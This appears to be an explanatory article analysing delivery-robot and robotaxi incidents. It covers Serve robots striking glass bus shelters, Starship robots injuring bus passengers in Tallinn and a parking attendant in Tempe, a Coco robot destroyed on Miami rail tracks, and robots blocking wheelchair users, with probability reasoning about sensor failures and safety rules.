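| Room with glass on half its walls | 96.8% | 78.9% |
| Glass hallway | 82.6% | 62% |
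| Building floor with glass around its center | 91.2% | 50.4% |

Ultrasound clearly helped in the head-on test but made no difference to detection in the angled test. Hopkins and colleagues attribute this to the speckle not falling in front of a background object. In an autonomous flight around a mock glass room, recall was 72.3 percent with the ultrasonic filter and 45.9 percent without it.

The system missed between a fifth and a half of the glass in real buildings, which are a better guide to how it would perform on a sidewalk. Stickers on the panes and objects within 10 centimeters behind them prevented speckles from forming. Bus shelters have advertisements, benches and people leaning on the glass, which could cause the same problem. The team also ran the software at two frames per second to reduce the load on the drone's processor. At that rate, a robot traveling at 5 mph covers 1.1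 meters between frames, although the system can run five times as fast with a dedicated processor core.

Hopkins told the reporter that because sound does not go through glass, the ultrasonic sensor can establish that there is "definitely something in front of you". Detecting an echo is easier than finding and mapping the pane, which is what the recall figures measure. A robot may not need the map to stop in time. If the ultrasonic sensor detects an obstacle at 1 meter and the lidar measures 5 meters of open space, the disagreement is enough reason to slow down. The robot can then recognize that it is uncertain instead of missing the pane entirely, provided its software does not let the lidar and camera readings override the echo.

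Ultrasonic sensors can also miss glass at an angle, because a smooth pane can deflect sound away from the sensor just as it deflects light. *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) describes these sensors as often limited by angular uncertainty. Serve said in 2023 that its robots carried lidar, ultrasonic sensors and cameras, according to Vision Systems Design's *Mobile Robots Use Machine Vision to Deliver Food* (2023). If those were the three systems that missed the shelter, ultrasound may have failed because the robot veered toward the glass at an angle. But Serve has since built a newer generation of robot, and neither of its accounts of the crash names the three systems.

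### Three layers with the same hole

Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, called the company's design a "Swiss cheese" approach, a term from accident research. Each safeguard is like a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Kashani said that when one sensor fails, the others usually catch it, but that all three failed in this crash.

Suppose each sensor misses 1 pane in 100, and the misses are independent. The chance that all three miss the same pane is

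0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or 1 in a million. Now suppose that one condition, such as flat light on a freshly washed pane, blinds all three sensors in 1 encounter in 1,000. The joint miss rate becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. This is a common-cause failure, and it makes the system a thousand times worse than the independent calculation suggests. Tests of each sensor by itself might not reveal it. A sensor that misses 10 panes in 1,000 looks the same on its own whether or not one of those ten is a pane that the other sensors miss too.

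Adding a sensor with a different weakness would help, but more sensors of the same sort would not, because the shared condition would blind them too. If ultrasound detected four out of five of the panes that every other sensor missed, close to Penn's head-on result with objects behind the glass, the rate at which all the sensors miss a pane would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. If it detected 99 in 100, the rate would fall to 1 in 100,000.

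The crash is some evidence about which calculation is nearer the truth. Serve launched about 50 robots in Chicago in September 2025, six months before the crash. Suppose, using invented figures, that each robot passes 20 shelters a day, and that on 1 pass in 200 its planned path would cross a pane if it failed to detect the glass. The fleet would then make five dangerous approaches a day. It would hit a shelter about every 200 days at a joint miss rate of 1 in 1,000, and about every 550 years at 1 in a million. Even with ten times as many dangerous approaches, a crash within six months would be unlikely at the second rate.

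So Kashani's word "unusual" is probably accurate about how often this happens but misleading about the cause. Either the sensors share a weakness, or each misses clean glass far more often than 1 time in 100. If each missed half of all clean panes, three independent sensors would still all miss one pane in eight. Serve could test this by driving robots toward washed panes at different angles and in different light, and counting how often all the sensors miss.

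### Slowing near shelters and staying out of them

After the crash, Serve updated its software so that robots slow down around bus shelters. An advantage of this method is that the map does not depend on the light. Its errors have other causes, such as a shelter missing from the list or a robot misjudging its position, so they are unlikely to coincide with a blinded lidar.

Slowing down gives the robot a few more chances to detect a reflection as it approaches, but it does not make the pane visible. The more certain benefit is a gentler impact, which matters at a shelter because someone may be sitting behind the glass. It will matter more if Serve runs its third-generation robots at their top speed, which is 11 mph according to the company's annual report. An impact at that speed has nearly five times the energy of one at 5 mph.

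Serve could go further and mark each pane on the map as a wall. The planner would then route around the pane even if every laser beam passed through it, as long as live readings could not erase the mark. Either version needs a complete map, so someone would have to record the shelters in each new area Serve enters. In December 2026 Serve was expanding to Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026).

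Coco prohibits its human operators from taking a robot through a bus shelter, however clear the way looks, and has given them more training on this. Operators only need to recognize the shelter's roof and posts, which are easier to see than a glass pane, so the rule also works at shelters that aren't on a map. It fails when an operator forgets it or is too busy to apply it, and it applies only when a person is choosing the route. As Coco's robots do more of their own driving, the company will have to build the same prohibition into the planner.

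Neither measure does much to prevent collisions with other glass. A map of shelters doesn't include a glass shop door that opens across the sidewalk, a café's wind screen or a pane that a glazier has propped against a van. Serve's robot would approach these at normal speed without registering any uncertainty, and Coco's rule would not require an operator to avoid them. The robot has to detect such glass as it travels.

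GlassGuard, which Guo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published in October 2026, uses a camera and lidar to locate glass. A vision model finds the glass in the camera image, and the lidar measures the frame around it. The software models a flat pane at that position, checks its angle against the image, and removes it if it doesn't match later views. The team tested the system on a wheeled robot over 2.1 kilometers, indoors and outdoors, by day and by night. It detected 85 percent of the glass at some point, but only 71 percent while the robot was still at least 5 meters away. Each frame took about 0.73 seconds to process, during which a robot moving at 5 mph would travel 1.6 meters.

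One rival method in the same tests mapped 98 percent of the glass within 2 meters, compared with 89 percent for GlassGuard. But it also marked an average of 290 cells per frame as glass where there was none, compared with 15 for GlassGuard. In some scenes, this false glass left the planner with a much shorter path or no path.

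## Robots that struck a worker or ran a red light: Tempe 2023 and Tallinn 2026

The Chicago crashes damaged only glass, but two collisions involving Starship's robots injured people. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2023, a robot reversed into a parking attendant. In Tallinn in October 2026, another robot entered a crossing on a red light, and passengers fell when a bus braked for it. Both robots moved again afterward, and that movement became part of each complaint against the company.

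### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on Monday, October 26, 2026, a Starship robot working for Bolt, an Estonian ride and delivery company, came from Tehnika Street and entered the crosswalk at Luise Street against a red signal. The driver of an approaching city bus noticed the robot and braked hard, but the bus still hit it, and standing passengers fell. Tallinn Transport, the municipal bus company, reported up to nine people injured, according to *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026). *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the figure as "at least nine." A camera on the bus recorded the impact, which pushed the robot across the road, according to *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026).

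The braking hurt the passengers, and the robot's weight and speed had almost nothing to do with it. Suppose the bus was traveling at 40 km/h, or 11 meters per second. Gentle braking, at 1.2 meters per second squared, would stop it in about 50 meters. Hard braking, at 5 meters per second squared, would stop it in about 12 meters but could throw standing passengers off their feet. If a robot enters the road 20 meters ahead, the driver must either hit it or endanger the passengers. A light robot at walking pace does limited damage when it bumps into a pedestrian, but if it wrongly enters a road and makes a vehicle brake, it can do much more harm than its size suggests.

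### How a robot can settle on the wrong light

Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, blamed the darkness, a lit advertisement behind the traffic lights, and two signals that lined up from the robot's viewpoint. The Machine Record identifies the two signals as the pedestrian and vehicle signals, but *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, identifies them as the signals for buses and for cars.

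The Chinese article adds that a light sensor had not worked properly and that Starship would fix the problem. This could mean a broken part or be a loose translation of a remark about a camera that failed to read the signal. A robot can test for a broken part and refuse to cross, but it gets no warning when a working camera records something green.

Under a 2017 amendment to Estonia's Traffic Act (*Liiklusseaduse muutmise seadus*, published in the official gazette Riigi Teataja), the pedestrian signal applies to delivery robots, and crossing with one is forbidden when the figure is red.

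A common kind of signal reader, which may differ from Starship's, starts from a map of where each signal stands. It predicts where the right lamp should appear in the camera image and searches a box around that spot for lit shapes. It then classifies their color and figure, and waits until several frames agree. If the robot's estimate of its own heading is wrong by 2 degrees, the predicted position of a signal 15 meters away shifts by

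15 m × tan 2° ≈ 0.5 m.

That is enough to bring a neighboring lamp into the box if it stands almost in line with the right one. That lamp may well be green, because signals for cars going the same way as the pedestrians often stay green for several seconds after the walking figure turns red, to give people time to clear the road.

Darkness makes the mix-up harder to notice. A camera needs a longer exposure at night, which can turn a bright lamp into a white disc with a colored rim and blur the outline of the figure. The dark housing, which would show whether the upper or lower lamp is lit, blends into the background. The software then has to rely mostly on color, and an advertisement can be the same color as the signal.

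Even when a robot reads signals accurately, its green readings can be wrong more often than its overall accuracy suggests. Suppose it reads the color correctly 99 times in 100, and the pedestrian signal is green a quarter of the time. In 400 readings, it will correctly read green 99 times and mistake red for green 3 times, so about 3 percent of its green readings are wrong. Checking extra frames helps little, because the same advertisement appears in them. This is a common-cause failure, like the one that probably hid the bus shelter from Serve's sensors, and it would make the robot confident in a wrong reading. None of the accounts mentions the robot hesitating at the curb or asking for help.

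Darkness alone is a weak excuse, since the sun sets in Tallinn before 3:30 p.m. in December. But the clocks had gone back the day before the crash, making this the first weekday of the season when it was fully dark at 6 p.m. If the robot had usually made its evening run in daylight or twilight until then, the junction may have looked different from what its software had handled before. Starship would know from its logs how often its robots had crossed there at night.

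A robot could protect itself by waiting to see the same lamp change from red to green before it crosses. This would rule out static advertisements but not vehicle signals, which often turn green at about the same moment as the walking figure, though crossing is usually safe then anyway. Sound is a more independent check, because a microphone would pick it up however the lamps looked. The amendment allows pedestrian signals to have a sounder that beeps intermittently on red and continuously on green, but not every crossing has one.

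Starship's reported explanation covers the signal but not why the robot, which should also have detected the approaching bus, didn't stop for it. The signal error may have caused this second mistake, because a planner that registers a green light may predict that traffic will stop and treat a moving bus as one about to brake. In an earlier incident reported by Daily Baltic, a delivery robot in Tallinn ran into the right wheel of a turning bus in April 2020, injuring no one.

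Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. This was a sensible first step because it prevents a repeat there whatever the cause was. It doesn't help at other crossings with a bright sign behind the signal, unless the company searches its map for them and reroutes its robots around those too.

### Who or what moved the robot

Tallinn Transport said the robot left before the police arrived. "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," one of its officials told the public broadcaster ERR. Wilkins reports that the robot continued on its delivery route. The Slovenian article *Trčila avtobus in dostavni robot* reports that it was thrown across the road, righted itself and drove off.

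Starship denied that the robot fled, but press accounts of its denial differ. According to The Machine Record's summary, telemetry showed that the robot "was moved" to the roadside, where it waited for several minutes. 凤凰网 reported Aaviksoo as saying that the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes before contact with the support team, and then moved off the road. The difference matters because a robot waiting in the road for ten minutes would block traffic.

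It is unclear from either version who or what moved the robot. It may have driven itself, with or without a person's approval, or a remote operator may have steered it. Starship says on its website that its robots are 99 percent autonomous, so people do some of the driving. A passer-by could also have carried or pushed it, as people in Tallinn do when robots get stuck in snow.

Starship maintains that the robot stayed at the scene, and Tallinn Transport maintains that it left before the police came. Both may be right if, for example, the robot waited ten minutes and then drove away. Time-stamped telemetry and the officers' arrival time would settle most of this. The bus video can show how the robot behaved just after the impact, but not what happened once it was out of view.

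Whether a person or software steered the robot away could have legal consequences. Tallinn Transport said that leaving an accident without meeting a participant's legal duties may be an offense. In *Eesti idufirma Starship Technologies pakirobot lubati liiklusesse*, a commentary on the robot law, the lawyer Sarap concludes that whoever controls a delivery robot is liable in the same way as a car driver. The law also requires each robot to display an identification number and its user's name and phone number, so a robot that leaves can still be traced. Estonian law treats the remote operator of a taxi as its driver, according to IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*. If a court applied the same reasoning to a delivery robot, a person who steered it away would be in a different legal position from a company whose software did so.

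Andrei Novikov, a board member of Tallinn Transport, said it was up to the police to determine what happened and why the robot drove away. News coverage through early November reported no police finding.

### A parking attendant in Tempe

The Tempe injury is better documented publicly because two fixed cameras filmed it and the university's police force released its report. It happened on the morning of September 22, 2023, outside a parking garage at Arizona State University. Trudy Perez, a parking employee, told the responding officer, Van Buhler, that she had waited for a robot to pass and then crossed behind it (*Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident*, 2023). She said it reversed and knocked her down, then started to leave and "tried to back into her again".

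Jeffrey Nix, a police analyst, reviewed the footage. The robot was traveling west on a sidewalk that crosses the garage's entrance. It moved forward about four feet, stopped suddenly and reversed to where it had started. It then waited while a pedestrian passed in front. When it set off again, Perez was walking northeast. She was almost completely behind it when it reversed a second time and struck her. She fell on her back. The robot drove forward several feet, then reversed a third time, toward her as she lay on the ground, but stopped before reaching her. It then left, stopping and starting, and a car entering the garage almost hit it.

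The video confirms one strike and one further approach. Van Buhler's phrase "changed direction the second time when it struck Perez" fits the second of the robot's three reversals, which knocked her down, rather than a second strike. Press accounts of the later lawsuit describe more strikes than the video shows. The headline of *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) describes the robot as "repeatedly striking" her, and Wilkins reports an allegation that it rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up.

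Perez sued Starship in 2026. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), she was 73 when she was injured, and the suit alleges that the company failed to operate the robot safely. It also states that doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture, and her law firm describes the impairment as lifelong. At the scene, the officer recorded back pain, difficulty walking and a cut of about four inches on her arm. Those signs are compatible with a fracture, but the police did not diagnose one. They closed the case as an information report with no crime, which leaves negligence for the civil court to decide.

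A Starship employee in Tempe told the officer that 19 robots were out and that he would ask the company for access to the footage. A Starship representative then said that retrieving any footage would take about 24 hours after the robots returned to their dock. He asked for Perez's details so that he could offer her insurance information and "promo codes". The offer drew attention a year later, when 404 Media published *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. KYMA reports that Starship gave the police video from the robot, but the released police report describes that video as still to come, and the copy that the university printed in July 2026 includes no supplement about it.

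The AI Incident Database's *Incident 813* mentions September 2023 in its description but lists the incident date as September 19, 2024, the day 404 Media released the police report. Sorting the entries by date therefore puts the Tempe injury in the wrong year.

### What the Tempe robot may have misread

The officer saw a vehicle trying to enter the garage during the first reversal, so the robot was probably clearing the driveway, although Nix's description mentions no vehicle at that point. The officer looked for a similar trigger for the reversal that struck Perez and found nothing in front of the robot. The robot may have detected a false obstacle, or a car farther away that it expected to turn in. The police report includes no explanation from Starship.

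Whatever prompted the reversal, the robot treated the space behind it as free. A map can easily contain that error because the robot has just driven over that ground, which is strong evidence that it was clear a second or two ago. If the rear sensors do not update that part of the map before the robot backs up, the map will not show a person who has stepped in behind it. Someone standing very close may also be in a sensor's blind zone.

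The third movement weakly supports the second of these ideas. By then the robot was several feet away, and it stopped short of the woman lying on the ground. Perhaps it detected her at that distance after failing to detect her at close range. It may also have reached the end of a planned maneuver, or a remote operator may have stopped it. Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer interviewed by KYMA, said that Arizona requires a human to monitor delivery robots remotely. It is unknown whether anyone was watching this one during those minutes.

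### Why contact should change the next move

Before a collision, a robot estimates the chance that the way is not clear. An unexpected contact shows that the estimate was probably wrong. Suppose the software puts the chance of an obstacle at 0.0005, and a bumper switch closes. The switch responds to 99 percent of real contacts, and in 1 of 10,000 moments without contact a jolt sets it off. Multiplying the odds gives

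(0.0005 / 0.9995) × (0.99 / 0.0001) ≈ 5,

or a probability of about 83 percent. With the earlier illustrative harm of 1,000, moving on now carries an expected harm of about 830. That exceeds even the penalty of 500 for stopping on a rail crossing, so the robot should stay where it is.

Moving can also do more harm after contact, because a person who has fallen may be against the wheels or under the body, where sensors have the poorest view, and travel in either direction could make the injury worse. The robot should therefore hold still, keep its ordinary route planner from restarting, and get a person to look through its cameras. If the robot is in traffic and someone has confirmed that nobody is touching it, it can move to the roadside and wait there, which is roughly what Starship says happened in Tallinn.

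None of this works unless the robot detects the contact. A bumper with a switch or pressure strip is simple and works in the dark, but it detects contact only where it is fitted. A strip across the front would not have detected a person behind the Tempe robot.

Motor current covers the whole body, because a robot that pushes against something needs more torque, and torque rises with current. Slopes have the same effect. On a 1-in-12 wheelchair ramp, a 35-kilogram robot needs a force of

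35 × 9.8 × 0.083 ≈ 28 newtons

just to keep climbing at a steady speed. A fixed alarm below that level would go off on every such ramp, while one above it could miss a gentle push against someone's leg. The software can do better by using the inertial unit to measure the slope and subtracting the expected force. Even then, a person who falls away at once may add too little load for long enough to register. The inertial unit can also detect the jolt of an impact, provided the software can tell it from a curb.

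If a robot's cameras are tracking a person a meter away and the track disappears without the person walking off, the person is most likely on the ground nearby. Many trackers delete an object after a few frames without a detection, which is reasonable when someone has turned a corner but dangerous when they were right beside the robot. Cameras also let a remote helper check the scene, though usually not underneath the robot.

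### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

On October 2, 2023, ten days after the Tempe injury, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran into her and stopped. It had detected the contact but misjudged it, so it then pulled toward the curb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

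Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published its report in January 2024, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The two firms found that the software had registered a collision but had got the pedestrian's position wrong and classified the crash as a side impact. Its fallback after a side impact was to leave the traffic lane. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly as the car was coming to its first stop, but did not classify or track them. The car stopped again only when one wheel turned differently from the others, which the software mistook for a vehicle fault.

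The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. A car stopped out of traffic is less likely to be hit from behind or to block others, and Cruise had faced months of complaints about cars that stalled in the street. But pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software could not confirm that. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update their software so that they would stay stopped after such a crash.

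The video can't show whether the Tempe robot detected the collision, but a log of its bumper, motor and inertial readings would. If the robot didn't detect the collision, it needed better contact sensing. If it did and its software drove on anyway, it needed a different rule for responding to collisions, as Cruise's car did.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, but the company left it out of its first public statements and did not state it plainly in its briefings to regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The detailed investigation followed that suspension and several government inquiries. There is no comparable public report on either Starship case, so the explanation for Tallinn still rests on Starship's own reading of its telemetry.

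## Robots that stopped in the wrong place: a Miami rail crossing and curb ramps

A robot that has just hit someone should stay still until a person has checked the scene. But staying still is harmful on a railroad track, or on a curb ramp that a wheelchair user needs to get out of the road. Collision avoidance does little to help in these places, because the robot causes the danger by staying still.

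### Fifteen minutes on the tracks

On the evening of Thursday, January 15, 2026, a Coco robot stopped on a rail crossing in Miami. Guillermo Dapelo noticed it at around 8 p.m. while walking his dogs. According to his account in FOX 26 Houston's *Caught on camera* (2026), an Uber Eats courier had called the company to report where the robot was, and a train arrived "within a matter of minutes". Dapelo's video shows a Brightline passenger train smashing the motionless robot. He estimated that the robot had been on the tracks for about 15 minutes, according to Fox Business' *SEE IT* (2026). Nobody reported an injury.

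Carl Hansen of Coco told Fox Business that the robot had "experienced a rare hardware failure while crossing railroad tracks". The robot was not making a delivery. Hansen said that Coco's robots crossed the same tracks several times a day and that human "safety pilots" monitored them in real time.

If a pilot was watching, the courier should not have needed to call. Hansen did not say when Coco's staff noticed the stall, whether they sent anyone, or whether they contacted Brightline. Perhaps they knew early on but had no way to move the robot or warn the train, which would mean Coco lacked a rescue plan. If they instead learned of the stall from the courier, with only minutes left, Coco had no working alarm. The 15-minute timeline is also weak evidence, because it is one man's estimate and he was describing a call that someone else made.

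Because the reported cause was hardware, we can't tell from the crash how well the robot classifies what is around it. Landymore writes in *Delivery Robot Gets Stuck on Train Tracks, Gets Obliterated by Locomotive* that it made no attempt to escape as the horn grew louder. But a robot with a dead motor would stay there whether its software had identified the train correctly, misidentified it or stopped running. The crash is better evidence of what can happen after a robot stops, since this one had no second way to move and nobody reached it in a quarter of an hour.

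Hansen called the event "extremely rare". Suppose, with invented figures, that hardware fails at random, that a robot breaks down once every 1,000 miles on average, and that robots use a 12-meter crossing five times a day. A breakdown would then happen on the tracks about once in 134,000 crossings, or once in 73 years. Coco may have been unlucky, or its robots may break down more often than assumed here. The crossing may also have contributed, by jolting a connector loose or catching a wheel in the gap beside a rail. Coco should check that possibility first, because it would make another failure there more likely.

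In an earlier incident in March 2022, a freight train hit a Starship robot that had become stranded at a crossing in Oregon, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 176* (2022).

### A congressman's questions and a possible second crash

On January 28, Florida congressman Patronis (2026) wrote to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents. He asked seven questions, including whether the crash had triggered a mandatory report, whether the board was investigating it, and whether the board was studying autonomous vehicles at rail crossings in general. He also asked whether its recommendations should differ for vehicles with and without passengers. He wrote that the robot was small but that he could imagine a far more severe collision.

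There may well have been no mandatory report. Railroads have to notify the NTSB of crashes that involve deaths, serious injuries, the evacuation of a passenger train or damage above set amounts, and no account of the Miami crash mentions any of these. Mid Bay News' *Powerful Oversight Requested After Brightline Train Slams Into Robot* (2026) noted that the NTSB had released no findings. The board does not appear to have published a reply to the letter since.

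There may have been a second crash a day later. According to the television report *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (Knese, 2026), a train destroyed a delivery robot in Fort Lauderdale on Friday. The report does not give the operator, crossing or time of day, and no other outlet appears to have confirmed a crash there.

The station's report probably describes the Miami collision but gives the wrong day and city. Dapelo's video was circulating by that Friday, so the station may have mistaken the day the story spread for the day of the crash. Patronis asked about only one collision, although he wrote almost two weeks later and would have had a stronger case with two. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026) also covers only the Miami crash. None of this rules out a second stall, but the evidence supports counting only one robot hit by a train that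 week.

### Getting a robot off a crossing

Drivers learn not to enter a rail crossing until there is room for their car on the far side. A robot can follow the same rule by checking for free ground beyond the last rail, with enough to spare in case someone steps into it. At 5 mph, it needs about 5.4 seconds to cover 12 meters. American crossing signals must give at least 20 seconds' warning of a train, so a working robot that starts across just before the lights flash can still clear the tracks. The rule prevents the robot from getting trapped behind a crowd or a parked scooter. It would not have prevented a motor failure, although quickly testing the motors and battery before crossing might catch some faults in time.

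Once a robot is on the tracks, getting off should override almost every other rule. In November 2026, a Waymo robotaxi stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* (2026). With the gates down and the lights flashing, it reversed through the gate arm to get clear, damaging the barrier, and no train hit it. A planner that treats a lowered gate as impassable would have kept the car on the tracks.

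Reserve power to leave takes very little energy. On a firm, level surface, a 35-kilogram robot might need a push of 3 percent of its weight to keep rolling. To travel 15 meters it would use

35 × 9.8 × 0.03 × 15 ≈ 154 joules,

or about 0.04 watt-hours. A phone battery holds several hundred times that. The harder part is keeping the reserve independent. A spare battery that feeds the same failed motor controller is no help, and neither is a spare controller if a wheel has jammed. A robot with separately driven wheels could keep two complete sets of battery, controller and motors, each strong enough to creep off the tracks alone.

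Many machines lock their brakes when the power fails so that they don't roll away on a slope. On railroad tracks, locked brakes also prevent a passer-by from pushing the robot clear. A release lever would solve that problem, but it would encourage people to walk onto the tracks to save a delivery robot, so a robot company should probably not rely on one.

The remaining option is to stop the train. A train at 60 mph that brakes at 1 meter per second squared needs about 360 meters and 27 seconds to stop. A crew is unlikely to spot a knee-high robot that far away at night, and braking can come too late even for a car. In an earlier crash that the NTSB investigated, a Brightline crew sounded the horn and applied the emergency brakes for an SUV on the tracks, but the train struck it and killed both occupants.

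A call to the railroad gives the crew much more room to stop. If a warning takes two minutes to pass from the robot company through a dispatcher to the crew, and the company calls three minutes before the train is due, the crew gets the message a minute before reaching the crossing, while the train is still 1.6 kilometers away. Fifteen minutes would have been ample. American crossings carry a blue sign with the railroad's emergency number and an identification number for the crossing, and a company could store both for every crossing on its map. The robot could raise the alarm automatically after about ten seconds without movement on the tracks. A person should look through its cameras before calling, because dispatchers will start to doubt the calls if they keep stopping trains for robots that have already moved on. The alarm also needs its own battery and modem, so that the fault that stops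 the robot doesn't disable the alarm too.

Coco could also route its robots over or under the tracks where a bridge or underpass exists. A detour in Miami would not have delayed any customer, because the robot wasn't carrying an order.

### A robot in the curb ramp

The Miami robot could not move. In Pittsburgh in October 2019, a Starship robot that was apparently working caused trouble by waiting at a spot set by its map.

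Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street. In an article excerpted by NCDJ (2019), a center for disability journalism, she wrote that the robot sat motionless on the far curb cut, the short ramp between the sidewalk and the road. It did not cross with the other pedestrians or move as the walk signal ran out. Ackerman was still in the street when the traffic light turned green. She climbed the curb beside the ramp, which gave her a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway up.

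She described the encounter on Twitter that afternoon, and the university paused Starship's tests less than two hours later, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Another wheelchair user, Heather Tomko, told the paper that a robot in the middle of the sidewalk had blocked her the same day. The Spoon relayed a report that a third wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, had been unable to get past a robot earlier that month.

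Starship first apologized. Its spokesman, Henry Harris-Burland, said robots were meant to wait behind the ramp and that a mapping error at that intersection had caused the problem. After reviewing the robot's video, the company issued a new statement without the apology. The company said Ackerman had traveled "past the robot without stopping", according to The Pitt News' *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident*.

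Ackerman replied that she could get past the robot and still be trapped by it, because she had to change her path and "it shouldn't have been where it was". The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Starship's video is evidence about whether her wheelchair stopped, while her complaint was about losing the ramp when traffic was about to move. Starship's explanation also confirms that the robot was in the wrong place.

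Starship updated its map to include more room at the intersection and began reviewing other intersections. Tests resumed that Friday with human supervision restored, according to Moss's *Food robot testing has resumed*. Ackerman had doubted that this kind of fix could work, telling The Pitt News, "I don't know if there's a place where it can wait."

The dimensions support her point. The Starship robot is about 57 centimeters wide. American standards have allowed curb ramps as narrow as 91 centimeters, and newer guidelines specify 122. A robot at one edge leaves 34 centimeters free on the narrower ramp and 65 centimeters, roughly the width of a power wheelchair, on the wider one. Better wheelchair detection can't create more space, so the robot has to wait somewhere else.

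Waiting directly behind the ramp also gets in the way of wheelchair users, who need level ground at the top to turn. A curb 15 centimeters high with a slope of 1 in 12 needs a ramp 1.8 meters long. Allowing another 1.2 meters for the landing, the robot should wait at least 3 meters from the road, or well to one side. Starting 3 meters back adds only about two seconds to a crossing at walking pace.

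This suggests a general rule that a robot may travel through some places but never wait in them. The map should mark rail crossings, crosswalks, ramps and their landings, doorways and bus stop boarding areas as no-waiting areas. Before entering one, the robot would check that it can leave on the other side. If someone blocks it halfway, it would back out or move aside if it can do so safely. The go, stop or ask rule gives the same result, since the harm of stopping is high in all these places.

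The far end of a crosswalk needs the same treatment, because a robot that stops there can be hit by a car. Landymore mentions a delivery robot that stopped there and was hit by a Waymo robotaxi, even though the car braked hard. A fixed map can't cover every case, because any stretch of road can become the wrong place to stop when an emergency vehicle approaches. In September 2025, someone in Hollywood filmed a Serve robot in the path of a fire truck on an emergency call.

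Anat Caspi directs an accessibility technology center at the University of Washington. Discussing the Pittsburgh incident in FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*, she said engineers were good at keeping robots from hitting things but not at making them behave socially. The robot on Forbes Avenue had performed perfectly by the usual measures of collision avoidance.

### When both sides give way

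On September 12, 2025, a Serve robot on a West Hollywood sidewalk blocked a man on a mobility scooter while maneuvering to get out of his way. The man, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, filmed part of the encounter. In KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), Chaney says that the robot kept blocking him, cut him off when he finally passed, and then stopped, causing his scooter to hit it. He says it then backed into him.

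Serve accepted much of this. The company said in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* that a system designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed a pedestrian close by and stopped fully, which Serve called its fail-safe state. Serve denied that the robot reversed, according to Soap Central, a weak source that relays local television coverage. The robot's wheel encoders would have recorded any backward movement, so Serve could check its log to find out whether the robot reversed.

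Two parties can block each other in this way even when both are trying to make room, because each responds to where the other was heading a moment ago. Suppose a scooter catches up with a robot in the middle of a sidewalk. The software predicts that the rider will pass on the right, so the robot moves left. The rider has chosen the left, sees the robot moving into the way, and swings right. But the software has just registered the rider's first move to the left, so the robot moves right and blocks the rider again.

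If two parties trying to pass each other both picked a side at random each time, the chance that they were still blocking each other after five tries would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent. But if both react to the last move with the same delay, they can mirror each other indefinitely, which computer scientists call a livelock. The same thing can happen when both stop, see that the other is still, set off again after a second or two, and stop again. Serve has not described its software in enough detail to confirm that this is what happened to Chaney, but it fits both accounts.

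Repeated failure is itself information that the robot could use. Suppose its predictions are right 90 percent of the time for people on foot but only half the time for scooters, which can't sidestep and need room to turn. Before the encounter, the software puts a 5 percent chance on having met someone it predicts badly. Each wrong prediction multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.1, or 5. After two,

(0.05 / 0.95) × 5 × 5 ≈ 1.3,

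which is a probability of 57 percent. After three it is 87 percent. A robot that kept this count would turn a run of confident errors into recognized uncertainty, and could then stop guessing and hold to one edge of the sidewalk until the rider was well past.

A scooter rider at 4 mph who takes a second to react and then brakes at 2 meters per second squared travels 2.6 meters before stopping. Caplin News' *‘It’s kind of adorable’* describes Serve's robots in Miami as stopping instantly when something unexpected happens. If a robot does that less than 2.6 meters ahead of such a rider, the rider will hit it unless they can steer away. In West Hollywood, proximity triggered the full stop, so the robot halted when a halt was most likely to cause a collision. A protective stop works best when the robot is driving toward the person. If the person is close behind and the path ahead is clear, the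 robot should slow gradually or keep moving.

Waiting for the other party to go first can fail too. Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer who travels with a guide dog, hoped that a delivery robot in her path would detect her and move away. It didn't move, and her dog sat down. To end such a standoff, the robot needs to back away after a set time and give a signal that someone who can't see it will notice.

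Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, along with accusations that he had staged the collision and, he said, death threats. Ackerman also faced a backlash. To avoid similar reactions, other people who find a robot stopped in the wrong place may reasonably decide not to report it.

### What wheelchair users and robot designers proposed

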